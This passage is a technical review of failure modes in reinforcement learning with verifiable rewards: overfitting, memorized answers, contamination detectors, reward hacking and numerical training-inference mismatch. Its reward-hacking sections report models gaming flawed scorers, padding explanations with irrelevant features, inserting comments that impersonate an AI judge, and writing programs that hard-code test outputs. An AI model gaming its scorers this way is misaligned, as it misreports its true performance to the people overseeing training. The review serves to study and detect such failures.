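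Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, trace the concentration to small groups. They prove that with unlimited rollouts and a KL penalty, the ideal update never lowers the probability of a correct solution. With a finite group, correct solutions that the group misses can lose probability, and they do when every sampled correct solution is more likely than every sampled wrong one. To illustrate this, they trained a toy classifier for 500 steps on a single input, a Persian cat, rewarding either "cat" or "Persian". One label always took over, and chance in the early samples decided which. Larger groups only delayed this outcome.

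As training went on, the toy classifier also became less accurate on Siamese cats, which were outside its training set. Its accuracy fell faster when the Siamese input was more like the training input. This result is only a loose guide to language models, because "Siamese" was a wrong answer for the training input and the updates therefore pushed that label down directly.

Concentration can contribute to overfitting when the model settles on a path that does not work on other problems. Which path takes over depends largely on how often the model tries each one early in training, so a shortcut that happens to fit one problem can displace a general method that the model tries less often. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* shows how strongly the starting point matters when there are no reference answers. In its experiments on single problems, each trained for 100 epochs, the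 model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only 3 of 25 cases. Strengthening existing preferences could still improve answers to unseen problems, so updates from a single prompt can include changes that also apply to other problems.

### The rank-1 substitution experiments

If problem-specific learning sits in a separate part of the weight changes, removing that part should lower training reward without changing test accuracy. The experiments behind "implicit reward overfitting" come close to this test. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix into simple patterns, called rank-1 components, and ranks them by strength. Ye and colleagues modified GRPO to keep only the strongest component. Each time, they scaled it up to the size of the full change, added it to the original weights and continued training from there. The scaling matters because the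 strongest component accounts for only a small part of the total change.

Ye and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the Countdown run and also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Standard GRPO again led clearly on training reward but only slightly on the test set. They conclude that the discarded components raise training reward without making the model better at new problems.

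The Countdown result is weak evidence that the model fitted particular puzzles. The public Countdown collection has about 490,000 puzzles, so at 32 per step one epoch would take more than 15,000 steps, which a six-hour run on one GPU could hardly have completed. The model was probably seeing nearly every training puzzle for the first time, so the training reward also measured performance on new puzzles. Differences in sampling or scoring between training and testing are therefore a more likely explanation for the mismatch. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so the 20-hour Llama run may have repeated some. A cleaner test would run for several epochs and then score the full and reduced models in the same way on training and held-out problems.

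The discarded components also affect abilities outside the training task. When Ye and colleagues removed them once from trained models, scores for instruction following, general knowledge and safety mostly fell. One 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 78.2% to 74.6% on instruction following and from 77.4% to 73.2% on safety, so the components cannot consist only of memorized training problems.

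## Memorized answers and how to detect them

Answer memorization means that a model recalls the answer to a prompt it has seen, without reasoning that supports the answer. It is the most extreme form of problem-specific learning. The model may still write out working first, so a single response rarely shows whether it memorized the answer. To find out, researchers alter the question or its reference answer, or compare many responses to the same question.

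A model that uses fewer solution paths can look like it has memorized answers because it repeats itself, but its reasoning still supports the answer. *Locked at the Entrance* (2026) sampled 256 responses to each of 200 MATH-500 problems from both Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained with reinforcement learning. The original model's responses to each problem had an average of 10.2 different first calculations, compared with 3.3 for the trained model. Pass@64 barely differed, at 0.950 for the original and 0.937 for the trained model.

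A model may also have memorized an answer during pretraining, when it learned from a vast collection of text. Web pages often print a competition problem next to its solution, and the model can memorize both. RLVR may later make the model more likely to recall such an answer, but the model did not learn it from the repeated training prompts. Testing the model both before and after RLVR helps identify where the answer came from.

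### Overfitting without memorization, and the reverse

Max Tan's Dafny run may have overfit without memorizing answers. Its validation reward fell late in training, and the training gave the model no reference answers to memorize, because the verifier accepts any program that meets the specification. However, the model could have memorized a particular program for each task, and the fall was within the margin of error.

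A model can also memorize a method and use it where it doesn't work. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems so that the usual technique no longer applied. Every model tested lost accuracy, and many errors came from using that technique anyway. A long training run in which one technique solves most problems could lower held-out accuracy this way, even if the model memorizes no answers.

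The evidence for the reverse case is clearer, though it doesn't come from RLVR. The models in *Reason to Rote* (2025) were trained on labelled examples, a few of them wrong, until they reproduced even the wrong labels. A model that had memorized "42+58=137" still gave the correct answer to 87+19. Its internal activity indicated that it still computed the correct answers to the mislabelled problems before overriding them. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which also studies supervised training, an "over-memorized" model scored higher on the GSM8K test set than a normally trained one.

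### Changing the numbers

A model that has memorized the answer to a question may keep giving that answer after a number in the question is changed. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies this test to problems that a model can answer without written reasoning, where memorized answers seem most likely. The test changes one number in each question, but not years, fractions or ordinals such as "3rd", because changing those could make the question meaningless. A reworded version with the original numbers serves as a comparison.

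*GeoLaux* (2025) tested for memorized answers and found little sign of them. It changed the values in 159 geometry problems and had people check the new versions. Accuracy did not change significantly, and the models almost never gave the original answers.

*Logic-RL* (2025) turns the idea into a score for training problems:

memorization score = accuracy on seen problems × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of solved problems that the model still solves after a small change. The memorization score is accuracy multiplied by one minus consistency. A model that solves 90% of its training puzzles, and still solves 80% of those after the change, scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

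A drop in accuracy on altered problems does not prove that the model memorized answers. It may have memorized a technique, as in *MATH-Perturb*, or the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. Applying the same changes to unseen problems would show how much they lower accuracy without memorization. Giving the original answer to an altered problem is more specific evidence that the model memorized it. A model that has memorized the original answer can still pass the test if it uses that answer to work out the altered one.

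### Cutting off the end of the question

A correct answer to a truncated question suggests that the model has seen the problem before, because nobody can reliably solve a problem without reading all of it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this test to check whether Qwen2.5 models had seen common mathematics benchmarks in pretraining. They gave each model the first 60% of each question and recorded how often it reproduced the rest word for word and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. The table gives these percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and, for comparison, Llama-3.1-8B.

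| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen reproduces the ending | Llama reproduces the ending | Qwen's accuracy, 60% of the question | Qwen's accuracy, full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0 | 43.4 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

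The contrast between the two AIME years suggests memorization, because the 2025 problems appeared after the model's release. The word-for-word endings are stronger evidence than the answers. Llama's low accuracy on truncated questions is largely uninformative, because this version solved only 1.6% of the full MATH-500 questions. The version trained to follow instructions solved 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the truncated ones, so either some answers can be guessed or Llama has memorized some too. Qwen's accuracy on truncated questions is still far higher.

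A low completion rate does not rule out contamination (test problems in the training data). When Wu and colleagues put the truncated questions in Qwen's chat format, the model's accuracy on them fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. Later training can also hide memorization. Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer model that had only been pretrained, reproduced 43.6% of the MATH-500 endings, but the chat version, which had further training, reproduced 7.4%.

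The test is also better suited to pretraining than to RLVR. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the question text, while RLVR trains it only on its responses. A model could therefore memorize an answer during RLVR without getting better at completing the question.

### Comparing repeated responses

Most tests for training data look for text to which the model assigns an unusually high probability. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang et al., 2025) explains why this works poorly after RLVR, which gives the model no fixed text to learn. RLVR makes responses more alike on both training prompts and unseen ones, so a detector has to pick up a difference in how alike they are.

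Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B for about six epochs on the *DAPO* problems and counted the three-word sequences that recurred in at least half of the responses to a prompt. Between steps 50 and 200, the number of recurring sequences that expressed mathematical steps rose from 856 to 4,673 on prompts seen in training and from 840 to 3,476 on unseen ones. Responses to most seen prompts settled into two to four patterns of reasoning.

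Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, works as follows. The model writes 32 responses to a problem. For each pair, the method counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one response into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one. Each response keeps only the distance to its nearest neighbor, NN. The score is the average of the k smallest of these 32 distances, with k = 10:

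Min-kNN = (NN₍₁₎ + NN₍₂₎ + … + NN₍ₖ₎) / k

A low score suggests that the model trained on the problem. Because the score uses nearest neighbors, a prompt with three tight clusters of responses gets a low score even if the clusters are far apart. The method needs no access to the model's weights or token probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues report detection accuracy as AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random seen problem as more likely to have been seen than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares the method with perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

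| Model | RLVR problems | Min-kNN AUC | Perplexity AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-32B | released model's own set | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | released model's own set | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | released model's own set | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | released model's own set | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | truth-teller and liar puzzles | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | truth-teller and liar puzzles | 0.68 | 0.56 |
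| DeepSeek-Math-7B | logical satisfiability | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | logical satisfiability | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The mean AUC for Min-kNN is 0.70, which is useful for comparing large groups of problems but too low to show that a model was trained on any single one. The results for the four released models are also hard to interpret because the seen problems came from the training sets, while the unseen ones came from AIME, MATH-500 and other benchmarks. Easier or more routine problems could draw similar responses without any training on them. Rewording the training problems left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.71 instead of 0.72 for DAPO-Qwen-32B, but a difference between sources would also remain after rewording. Running the detector on the same models before RLVR would be a better check.

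The puzzle experiments avoid this problem because the seen and unseen puzzles are of the same kind. But each experiment used only 50 seen and 50 unseen puzzles, so the standard error of the AUC is about 0.05. The AUC of 0.80 is therefore clearly better than chance, but the AUC of 0.57 is not.

Other detectors have been less consistent. Tao and colleagues ask the model for a second, different solution and check whether its uncertainty rises and falls in the same places as in the first. They found large improvements over older methods, but their detector averaged only 0.51 in the Min-kNN experiments. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 0.70 for Tao's detector on one model and 0.44 on another. Their own detector, which uses the model's internal activations, reached 0.54 to 0.80 on three models. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen problems, it caught at most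 46% of the seen ones. The *LaRA* figures are rough because they rest on 30 seen and 30 unseen problems per model.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that a model had trained on a problem, not that it had memorized the answer. A model that soundly derives the answer the same way every time scores as low as one that recites it.

### Training on wrong answers

In the wrong-label test, researchers replace the reference answers with wrong ones and check whether the reward rises. Sound reasoning alone should not raise the reward. The test also works with a single training problem.

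What the model learns depends on where the wrong answers come from. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced and that had been marked wrong. They inspected 20 of them and found that eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. Rulin Shao and colleagues had trained on this dataset in 2025 and found that MATH-500 accuracy came within 5% of the result with correct labels. Because some of the answers marked wrong were right, that finding is weaker evidence that RLVR tolerates errors than it first appeared.

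They used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem and GPT-5 to compare them with the labels, then checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. With 64 problems per step, one epoch took about 200 steps.

When all the training labels were wrong, average accuracy on the test benchmarks peaked near step 200 and then declined. With correct labels, it rose until about step 600, or three epochs, and did not improve over the next 50 steps. The model trained on wrong labels finished below the one trained on correct labels by 9 points on MATH-500, 10 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. The wrong-label model did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so its early improvement probably came largely from learning the answer format. Making just 10% of the labels wrong lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

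Benchmark accuracy peaks at the end of the first epoch, so the decline begins when the model starts seeing the same prompts again. Zhu and Kang call this overfitting, but it does not meet the strict definition, because the training reward counts agreement with wrong answers while the benchmarks count correct ones. Accuracy would fall in any model that began repeating its old mistakes more often. The model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, which fits this explanation, since it already tended to give those wrong answers. Testing the model on held-out problems with wrong labels from the same source could help to distinguish this from memorization. If the reward also rose on those problems, the model would be learning a general habit, whereas a rise only on the training prompts would point to memorization.

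Random labels test memorization more cleanly because the model has no existing preference for them. Zhu and Kang also trained with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answers. They stopped after two epochs because accuracy was collapsing, and the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower on the benchmarks than before training. The drop shows that training hurt performance on other problems, but only the reward on the training prompts could show whether the model had memorized the numbers.

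### Spurious rewards and stored answers

A spurious reward is one that does not depend on sound reasoning, such as a reward given by coin flip or for matching a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues repeated earlier experiments in which such rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 but barely improved Llama's or lowered it. They argue that training helped Qwen recall benchmark answers it had memorized during pretraining.

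Part of the improvement comes simply from the model getting used to the chat format. Before any RLVR, it scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the chat format and 72.2% without it, so getting used to the format alone could raise its score by more than 20 points. The supposed improvements from RLVR largely brought the model up to the 72.2% it already scored without the format.

To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues generated RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained on 700 expressions of one length and validated on 300 others, with partial reward for answers close to the correct value. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on 5-step and 10-step problems. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

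This supports the contamination explanation but does not rule out others. The long decimal arithmetic problems were new, but they also differed from competition mathematics in other ways, and the reward was different too. New competition problems would make a closer comparison.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside the model. They followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through training that rewarded incorrect answers. The model assigned higher probability to the correct answers on MATH-500, but became worse at predicting the full text of the questions and answers. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B became worse at predicting both the correct answers and the full text. Qwen3-8B showed similar but weaker signs of recall than Qwen2.5.

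Yan and colleagues traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the network's 28. They treated MATH-500 questions as leaked if the model had answered them wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. Restoring part of the original weights in those three layers cut accuracy on the leaked questions from 98% to 86%, but had no effect on the corresponding questions from LiveMathBench, the clean comparison.

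However, the definition of "leaked" is loose. The same MATH-500 group was supposed to contain questions the untrained model got wrong, but that model scored 78% on it in this experiment, so many of the apparent gains may reflect format or chance. Yan and colleagues also count MinervaMath as contaminated, although Qwen could reproduce the endings of almost none of its questions.

A more selective experiment dampened the suspect circuit only when a detector found signs of recall. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly got right, it got 19 wrong again. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so accuracy there stayed the same. This is good evidence that spurious rewards activated some stored answers in Qwen. The other 109 correct answers could come from recall that the intervention missed, or from something else, such as a better answer format.

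### How contamination can hide overfitting

Contaminated test problems are not held out, even if they never appear among the RLVR prompts. If training makes a model better at recalling their answers, the test score can rise while accuracy on new problems falls.

Suppose half the problems in a test leaked into pretraining. During RLVR, accuracy on the leaked half rises from 70% to 85%, while accuracy on the clean half falls from 50% to 42%. The overall score rises from 60% to 63.5%, although the model has become 8 points worse at new problems. The inflated score also makes the generalization gap look smaller. If training instead disrupts recall of the leaked answers, the score may drop with no loss of reasoning ability.

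This matters for the 20-epoch plateau that Chen and colleagues found, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH-500 are the pair with the strongest signs of contamination. The flat MATH-500 curve could hide a decline on problems the model had not seen in pretraining. But pass@1 also held steady on their two harder benchmarks, including MinervaMath, where the completion test found almost no contamination. A large hidden decline therefore seems unlikely.

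## How overfitting differs from reward hacking and numerical collapse

Training reward can exceed a model's true performance on new problems for two reasons. The model may do better on the problems it trained on, or the scorer may give it credit that it has not earned. Subtracting in two steps separates them:

training reward − true held-out performance = (training reward − measured held-out reward) + (measured held-out reward − true held-out performance)

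The first bracket is the generalization gap, which compares the same scorer's results on training problems and held-out problems. The second bracket is the measurement gap, which compares the training scorer's results with those of an error-free scorer on the same responses to held-out prompts. Overfitting widens the generalization gap, and reward hacking widens the measurement gap. On mathematics problems with known answers, the measurement gap is usually small, provided that "true performance" means getting the final answer right.

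### Training on a scorer with a known flaw

The measurement gap is hard to observe because anyone who had a perfect scorer would train on it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute the true score. The task uses small authorization policies, which are ordered lists of rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. The model explains a decision by citing the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can find every minimal set of features that determines the decision. The true reward combines precision (how many of the cited features matter) with recall (how much of a minimal set the model cited), minus penalties for excess length or a wrong decision.

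They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliberately flawed scorers. One scorer, the sufficiency proxy, checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. It does not penalize irrelevant features, so citing all ten always passes. Over 150 steps, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. One response from late in training cited eight features when three were enough.

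In the first of those runs, the model was tested on 96 held-out cases from four policies it never trained on. Measured reward on these cases ended at 0.940, while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, leaving a measurement gap of 0.273. A developer who saw only the 0.940 would have concluded that training had gone well. The reward logged during training ended at 1.000, so the generalization gap was about 0.06. That figure is rough because the training log and the final test measured reward differently, but the measurement gap clearly accounts for most of the 0.333 difference between logged training reward and true reward. Two models trained on the exact reward from the same starting point reached 0.838 and 0.905, so the flawed scorer caused the decline.

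The size of the harm varied a lot. Arunkumar and colleagues compared the sufficiency proxy with exact scoring in ten further runs on a different software setup. The proxy lowered true reward by 0.017 to 0.096 in these runs, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments. It did some harm in all ten, and the loss exceeded two standard errors in seven. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the smaller effect.

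A large gap between measured and true reward can occur without hacking. Another of their scorers checked only whether the model stated the right decision, not its reasons. The model could already do that, so measured reward reached 1.000 almost at once and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. True reward ended at 0.714, close to where it began, and the model had not learned to exploit anything. A gap suggests hacking when it grows during training and a change in behavior explains it, such as the padded citations.

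The measurement gap can also be negative. When the scorer used an outdated policy with one rule missing, measured training reward ended at 0.619, although true held-out reward reached 0.875. A negative measurement gap can cancel out a positive generalization gap, so comparing training reward directly with true performance could miss both.

### An AI judge and an answer checker on the same problems

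Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on the same AIME-like problems with two different scorers. They split the problems at random into equal training and validation halves. In one condition, a checker compared the final answer with a reference answer, as in ordinary RLVR. In the other, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answer was correct, using the question and the visible solution but not the reference answer or the model's hidden reasoning. The reward was the share of eight such verdicts in the model's favor.

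The judge was a realistic but weak supervisor that solved about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it.

Kenton and colleagues had reference answers for every problem, so they could track true accuracy even in the judge condition, which never trained on it. They also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the answers' actual correctness, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. This coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it reflects both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers.

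On the validation problems, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. The judge's agreement with the facts fell steadily. This is reward hacking because reward rose while accuracy fell on problems that the model had not trained on. The model began inserting comments that impersonated the judge, in about 90% of responses by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

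Two variations support this reading. In the first, weakening the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words sped up the hacking on the same problems. In the second, the same model also played a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided and received whatever share of the reward the solver did not. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near that level. The critic may not account for all of the improvement, because those runs also used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch for writing solutions, and slower training would also delay hacking.

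The answer checker was harder to exploit than the judges, and the run that used it reached a higher peak accuracy, 77%. But that run also had a much larger gap between training and validation reward than either kind of judge run.

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with a random 20% of the training problems. With the answer checker, training reward rose faster than before but validation reward was lower, so the gap between them widened sharply. With the judge, the gap widened only a little, though validation accuracy was also lower. Kenton and colleagues call the widening overfitting, but the strict definition requires validation reward to fall over time, and a lower validation reward than in the full-data run does not by itself show that it did.

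They say they do not understand why the checker's gap is larger. An appendix conjectures that exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on almost any question, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular questions. Updates that teach the model to impersonate the judge would then help on nearly every prompt, so their benefit would carry over almost completely to held-out ones. A ceiling may also play a part. If one trick fools the judge on most problems, training and held-out rewards both approach the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap. The evidence is thin, since the full-data result compares seven judge runs, four of them with the critic, with a single run of the answer checker.

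A small generalization gap doesn't rule out reward hacking when the scorer can make mistakes. Held-out problems show whether what the model learned works on new problems, and a trick that exploits the scorer's mistakes can work very well on them, as it could in the Dafny run with its weak specifications.

### When the run itself breaks down

In numerical collapse, training reward usually falls along with held-out accuracy. The cause is often a mismatch between two parts of the RLVR system, the fast sampling engine that generates rollouts and the separate training engine that computes updates. Both load the same weights and should assign the same probability to every token, but in practice their probabilities differ slightly.

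The differences start with rounding. Most training uses a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice, each sum rounds back to 1. If it instead adds the two small numbers first and then adds their total, 0.006, to 1, the result rounds up to 1.0078. The two engines add up long lists of numbers in different orders, so their results differ for the same reason.

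The effect is negligible on most tokens, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example where it changed the most likely next token. The sampling engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine, with identical weights, would have continued with a colon and a line break.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work out which tokens suffer most. If the training engine gives a token probability p and the sampling engine gives it q, then

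p / q = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for the token. When e^ε is 3, the ratio is 1.2 for a token with p = 0.9 and 2.8 for a token with p = 0.1. The same numerical disagreement therefore distorts unlikely tokens far more than likely ones.

Yu and colleagues found that rounding explains the small disagreements they measured in an ordinary model. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few subnetworks chosen by a router, also had rare but extreme disagreements. A tiny numerical difference can make the two engines choose different subnetworks, and the error then spreads through the later layers.

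The ratio matters because the update treats the rollouts as if the training engine had generated them. Multiplying each token's contribution by p / q would correct this bias on average, but a few huge ratios would dominate the update. Developers therefore cap or discard large ratios, which leaves some of the bias.

The bias can make an update move a token's probability in the wrong direction. In the first ten steps of one run on GSM8K, 17.3% of tokens became more likely despite a negative advantage or less likely despite a positive one. When the engines agreed exactly, this happened to no tokens. Longer responses make the problem worse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the gradient error is at most proportional to the square of the response length. In their runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps,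 which raises that limit at least ninefold.

### Is rounding the cause?

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, switched the number format from BF16 to FP16 and kept the same problems. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range, so its steps are eight times finer. The switch made the mismatch between the training and inference engines about 24 times smaller over whole responses.

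The training set was 1,460 MATH problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound method should eventually bring training accuracy close to 100%. With BF16, GRPO's training accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then fell. With FP16, it reached 99%. The BF16 and FP16 runs both repeated the same small set of problems, so repetition alone cannot explain the collapse. An overfitting model would also have maintained its accuracy on the training problems.

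*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* removes the disagreement altogether by using VeXact, a sampling engine that reproduces the training engine's probabilities bit for bit. With an ordinary sampling engine, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same setup stayed stable and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Only the sampling engine differed, so the mismatch was enough to cause the decline.

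During that collapse, the difference between training reward and benchmark score shrank from 0.281 to 0.188. This difference is not a generalization gap, because AIME problems are not drawn from the training distribution, but it shows why gaps alone are not enough to diagnose a failing run without also checking the level of training reward.

Zhang and colleagues question whether the problem is purely numerical. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 *DAPO* problems, and the run collapsed around step 300. Switching to FP16 did not prevent the collapse. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small, even with the same number format and engines. If the mismatch were only background rounding noise, the size of the updates should hardly affect it.

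They suggest that late in training, large and noisy updates move the model into a region where small rounding differences have larger effects. The mismatch then makes the updates even noisier. This mechanism is a hypothesis, but a fix based on it stabilized both a 4-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model in their tests. The fix halves the learning rate at regular intervals of about 1.8 times the step at which response length surges.

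The three sets of results can be reconciled. VeXact shows that a run can fail because of the mismatch, and the learning-rate experiment shows that training affects how large the mismatch becomes. FP16 reduces the mismatch but does not remove it, and that reduction may be enough to prevent collapse in one model but not in another. Running VeXact in the setup where FP16 failed would show whether the collapse still happens without any mismatch.

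Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of data. At 64 problems per step, 300 steps give about 1.5 visits per problem on the full set, about 6 on a quarter of the data, and about 59 on 2.5% of it. The run on a quarter of the data collapsed later than the full run, and the run on 2.5% was still improving at step 300. If repetition caused this collapse, the runs on less data should have collapsed first.

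### Warning signs and their limits

Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before every collapse they observed, so it can serve as an early warning. The size of the gradient often surges too. The gradient should shrink as a model masters its training problems, because there is less left to learn, so a growing gradient suggests that it has become mostly noise.

The usual signs of numerical collapse may not appear in the logs. In one GRPO run with Qwen3-1.7B, the training engine recalculated the token probabilities for the update. Training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the usual measures of how far the model had moved stayed almost flat. The gradient spiked later. In another run, which used the sampling engine's recorded probabilities, reward also dropped to about 0.4, but without a comparable spike in the training loss. With VeXact, reward stayed near 0.93.

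Policy entropy is a less useful guide because it can fall in a healthy run, an overfitted run, or a run that is about to collapse. The runs that Zhang and colleagues stabilized kept higher entropy than those that failed.

### Programs that hard-code the tests

Some failures are both overfitting and reward hacking. For example, a model trained on programming problems with fixed tests might learn to write programs that recognize the test inputs and return the expected outputs. This is overfitting because the model has memorized answers, and reward hacking because the programs pass without solving the problems.

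The two-part split classifies this differently depending on whether the model can see the tests. If the tests appear in the prompt, the model can copy their outputs on new problems too. Measured reward might then be 1.0 on both training and held-out problems while only 30% of the programs actually work, so the whole difference is a measurement gap.

If the tests are hidden, the model can only have learned the outputs through repeated training on those problems, which is difficult for long outputs but feasible for a yes or a no. Memorized outputs don't help on held-out problems, where measured reward might be 0.3, equal to true performance. Under the split, the whole difference now counts as generalization gap, even though the training programs still hardcode outputs as before.

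The split counts only hacking that carries over to held-out problems. To catch the rest, developers can take the programs the model wrote for the training problems and run them on new tests for the same problems. If true performance on the training problems is also 0.3, the training reward was inflated. If the programs pass the new tests, the model learned to solve those problems but has difficulty with others.

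### The process-control run

In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to tune controllers that hold a chemical process at a target value. The model chooses three numbers, the controller's gains, and a simulation shows whether the process settles close enough to the target without overshooting too far. On a fixed validation set of 200 held-out processes, the model succeeded on 109 at step 100 but only 38 at step 800. This drop of about 35 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

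The run generated 20 new prompts at every step, or 16,000 in all, so the model could not have fitted particular prompts by revisiting them. The result still looks like overfitting, and Shou and colleagues describe it as over-optimization toward the training distribution.

Reward hacking does not fit the evidence well either. The training reward used the same simulator and definition of success as the validation test. A successful controller always earned at least 0.5 and an unsuccessful one at most 0, so the model could not gain much by producing controllers that failed. The moving average of training reward also peaked near step 100, whereas it should have kept rising under either overfitting or hacking.

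The remaining explanation is that the model got worse at its task, probably through unstable or badly directed updates. Dividing by the group's standard deviation may have caused this, because when all four controllers in a group succeed and differ only slightly in quality, the division turns those slight differences into full-sized updates. Low precision may also have caused it, since Shou and colleagues trained and validated the model in a 4-bit format. They did not isolate the cause.

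Testing the checkpoints from steps 100 and 800 on the same batch of newly generated training prompts would help identify the cause. If the later checkpoint did worse on these prompts too, the model had simply deteriorated. If it did better, the training prompts must differ from the validation cases in some way that matters, and the model had specialized in the wrong distribution.

### Overfitting followed by instability

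A run can also overfit first, with training reward rising while held-out accuracy falls, and later collapse, with both falling. Giving the whole run a single label would hide one of these failures, and comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss the overfitting.

Kenton and colleagues' answer-checker run showed a milder version of this. It had a large gap between training and validation reward, and validation accuracy levelled off. Then, about 40% of the way through, training reward began to fall. The plateau came first, so the later instability cannot have caused it, but we don't know whether the close fit to the training problems helped destabilize the run.

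Two restarts from a checkpoint taken before the collapse could answer that question. The first keeps the training problems but switches to an engine without mismatch. If training reward keeps rising while held-out accuracy keeps falling, the overfitting does not depend on the numerical fault. The second keeps the engine but switches to new problems. If the run still collapses at about the same point, further repetition of the old problems was not needed to cause the collapse. Fitting before the checkpoint could still have contributed, so a run on new problems from the start would give a firmer answer.

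The table lists the main causes and the experiments that distinguish them. Each experiment should change one thing and keep the number of steps the same.

| Cause | Signature | Experiment that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to repeated prompts | Training reward rises while measured held-out reward falls | Train on many more prompts from the same source; the fall should disappear or come later |
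| Reward hacking that carries over | Measured reward rises on training and held-out prompts, but true performance does not | Score saved held-out responses with a more reliable scorer, then retrain on the same prompts with that scorer |
| Hard-coded outputs for hidden tests | Training reward is high, but measured held-out reward is low | Run the training programs on new tests for the same problems |
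| Mismatch between engines | Training reward and held-out accuracy fall together, usually after the mismatch has grown | Restart from an earlier checkpoint with engines that agree exactly |
| Updates that are too large or noisy | Training reward and held-out accuracy fall together, even when the engines agree exactly | Restart from the same checkpoint with exact engines and a lower learning rate |
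| Training and validation prompts that differ in kind | Validation accuracy falls although the model rarely or never sees a prompt twice | Score early and late checkpoints on new prompts from the training source; the later one should do better |

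## How many passes over the data a model tolerates

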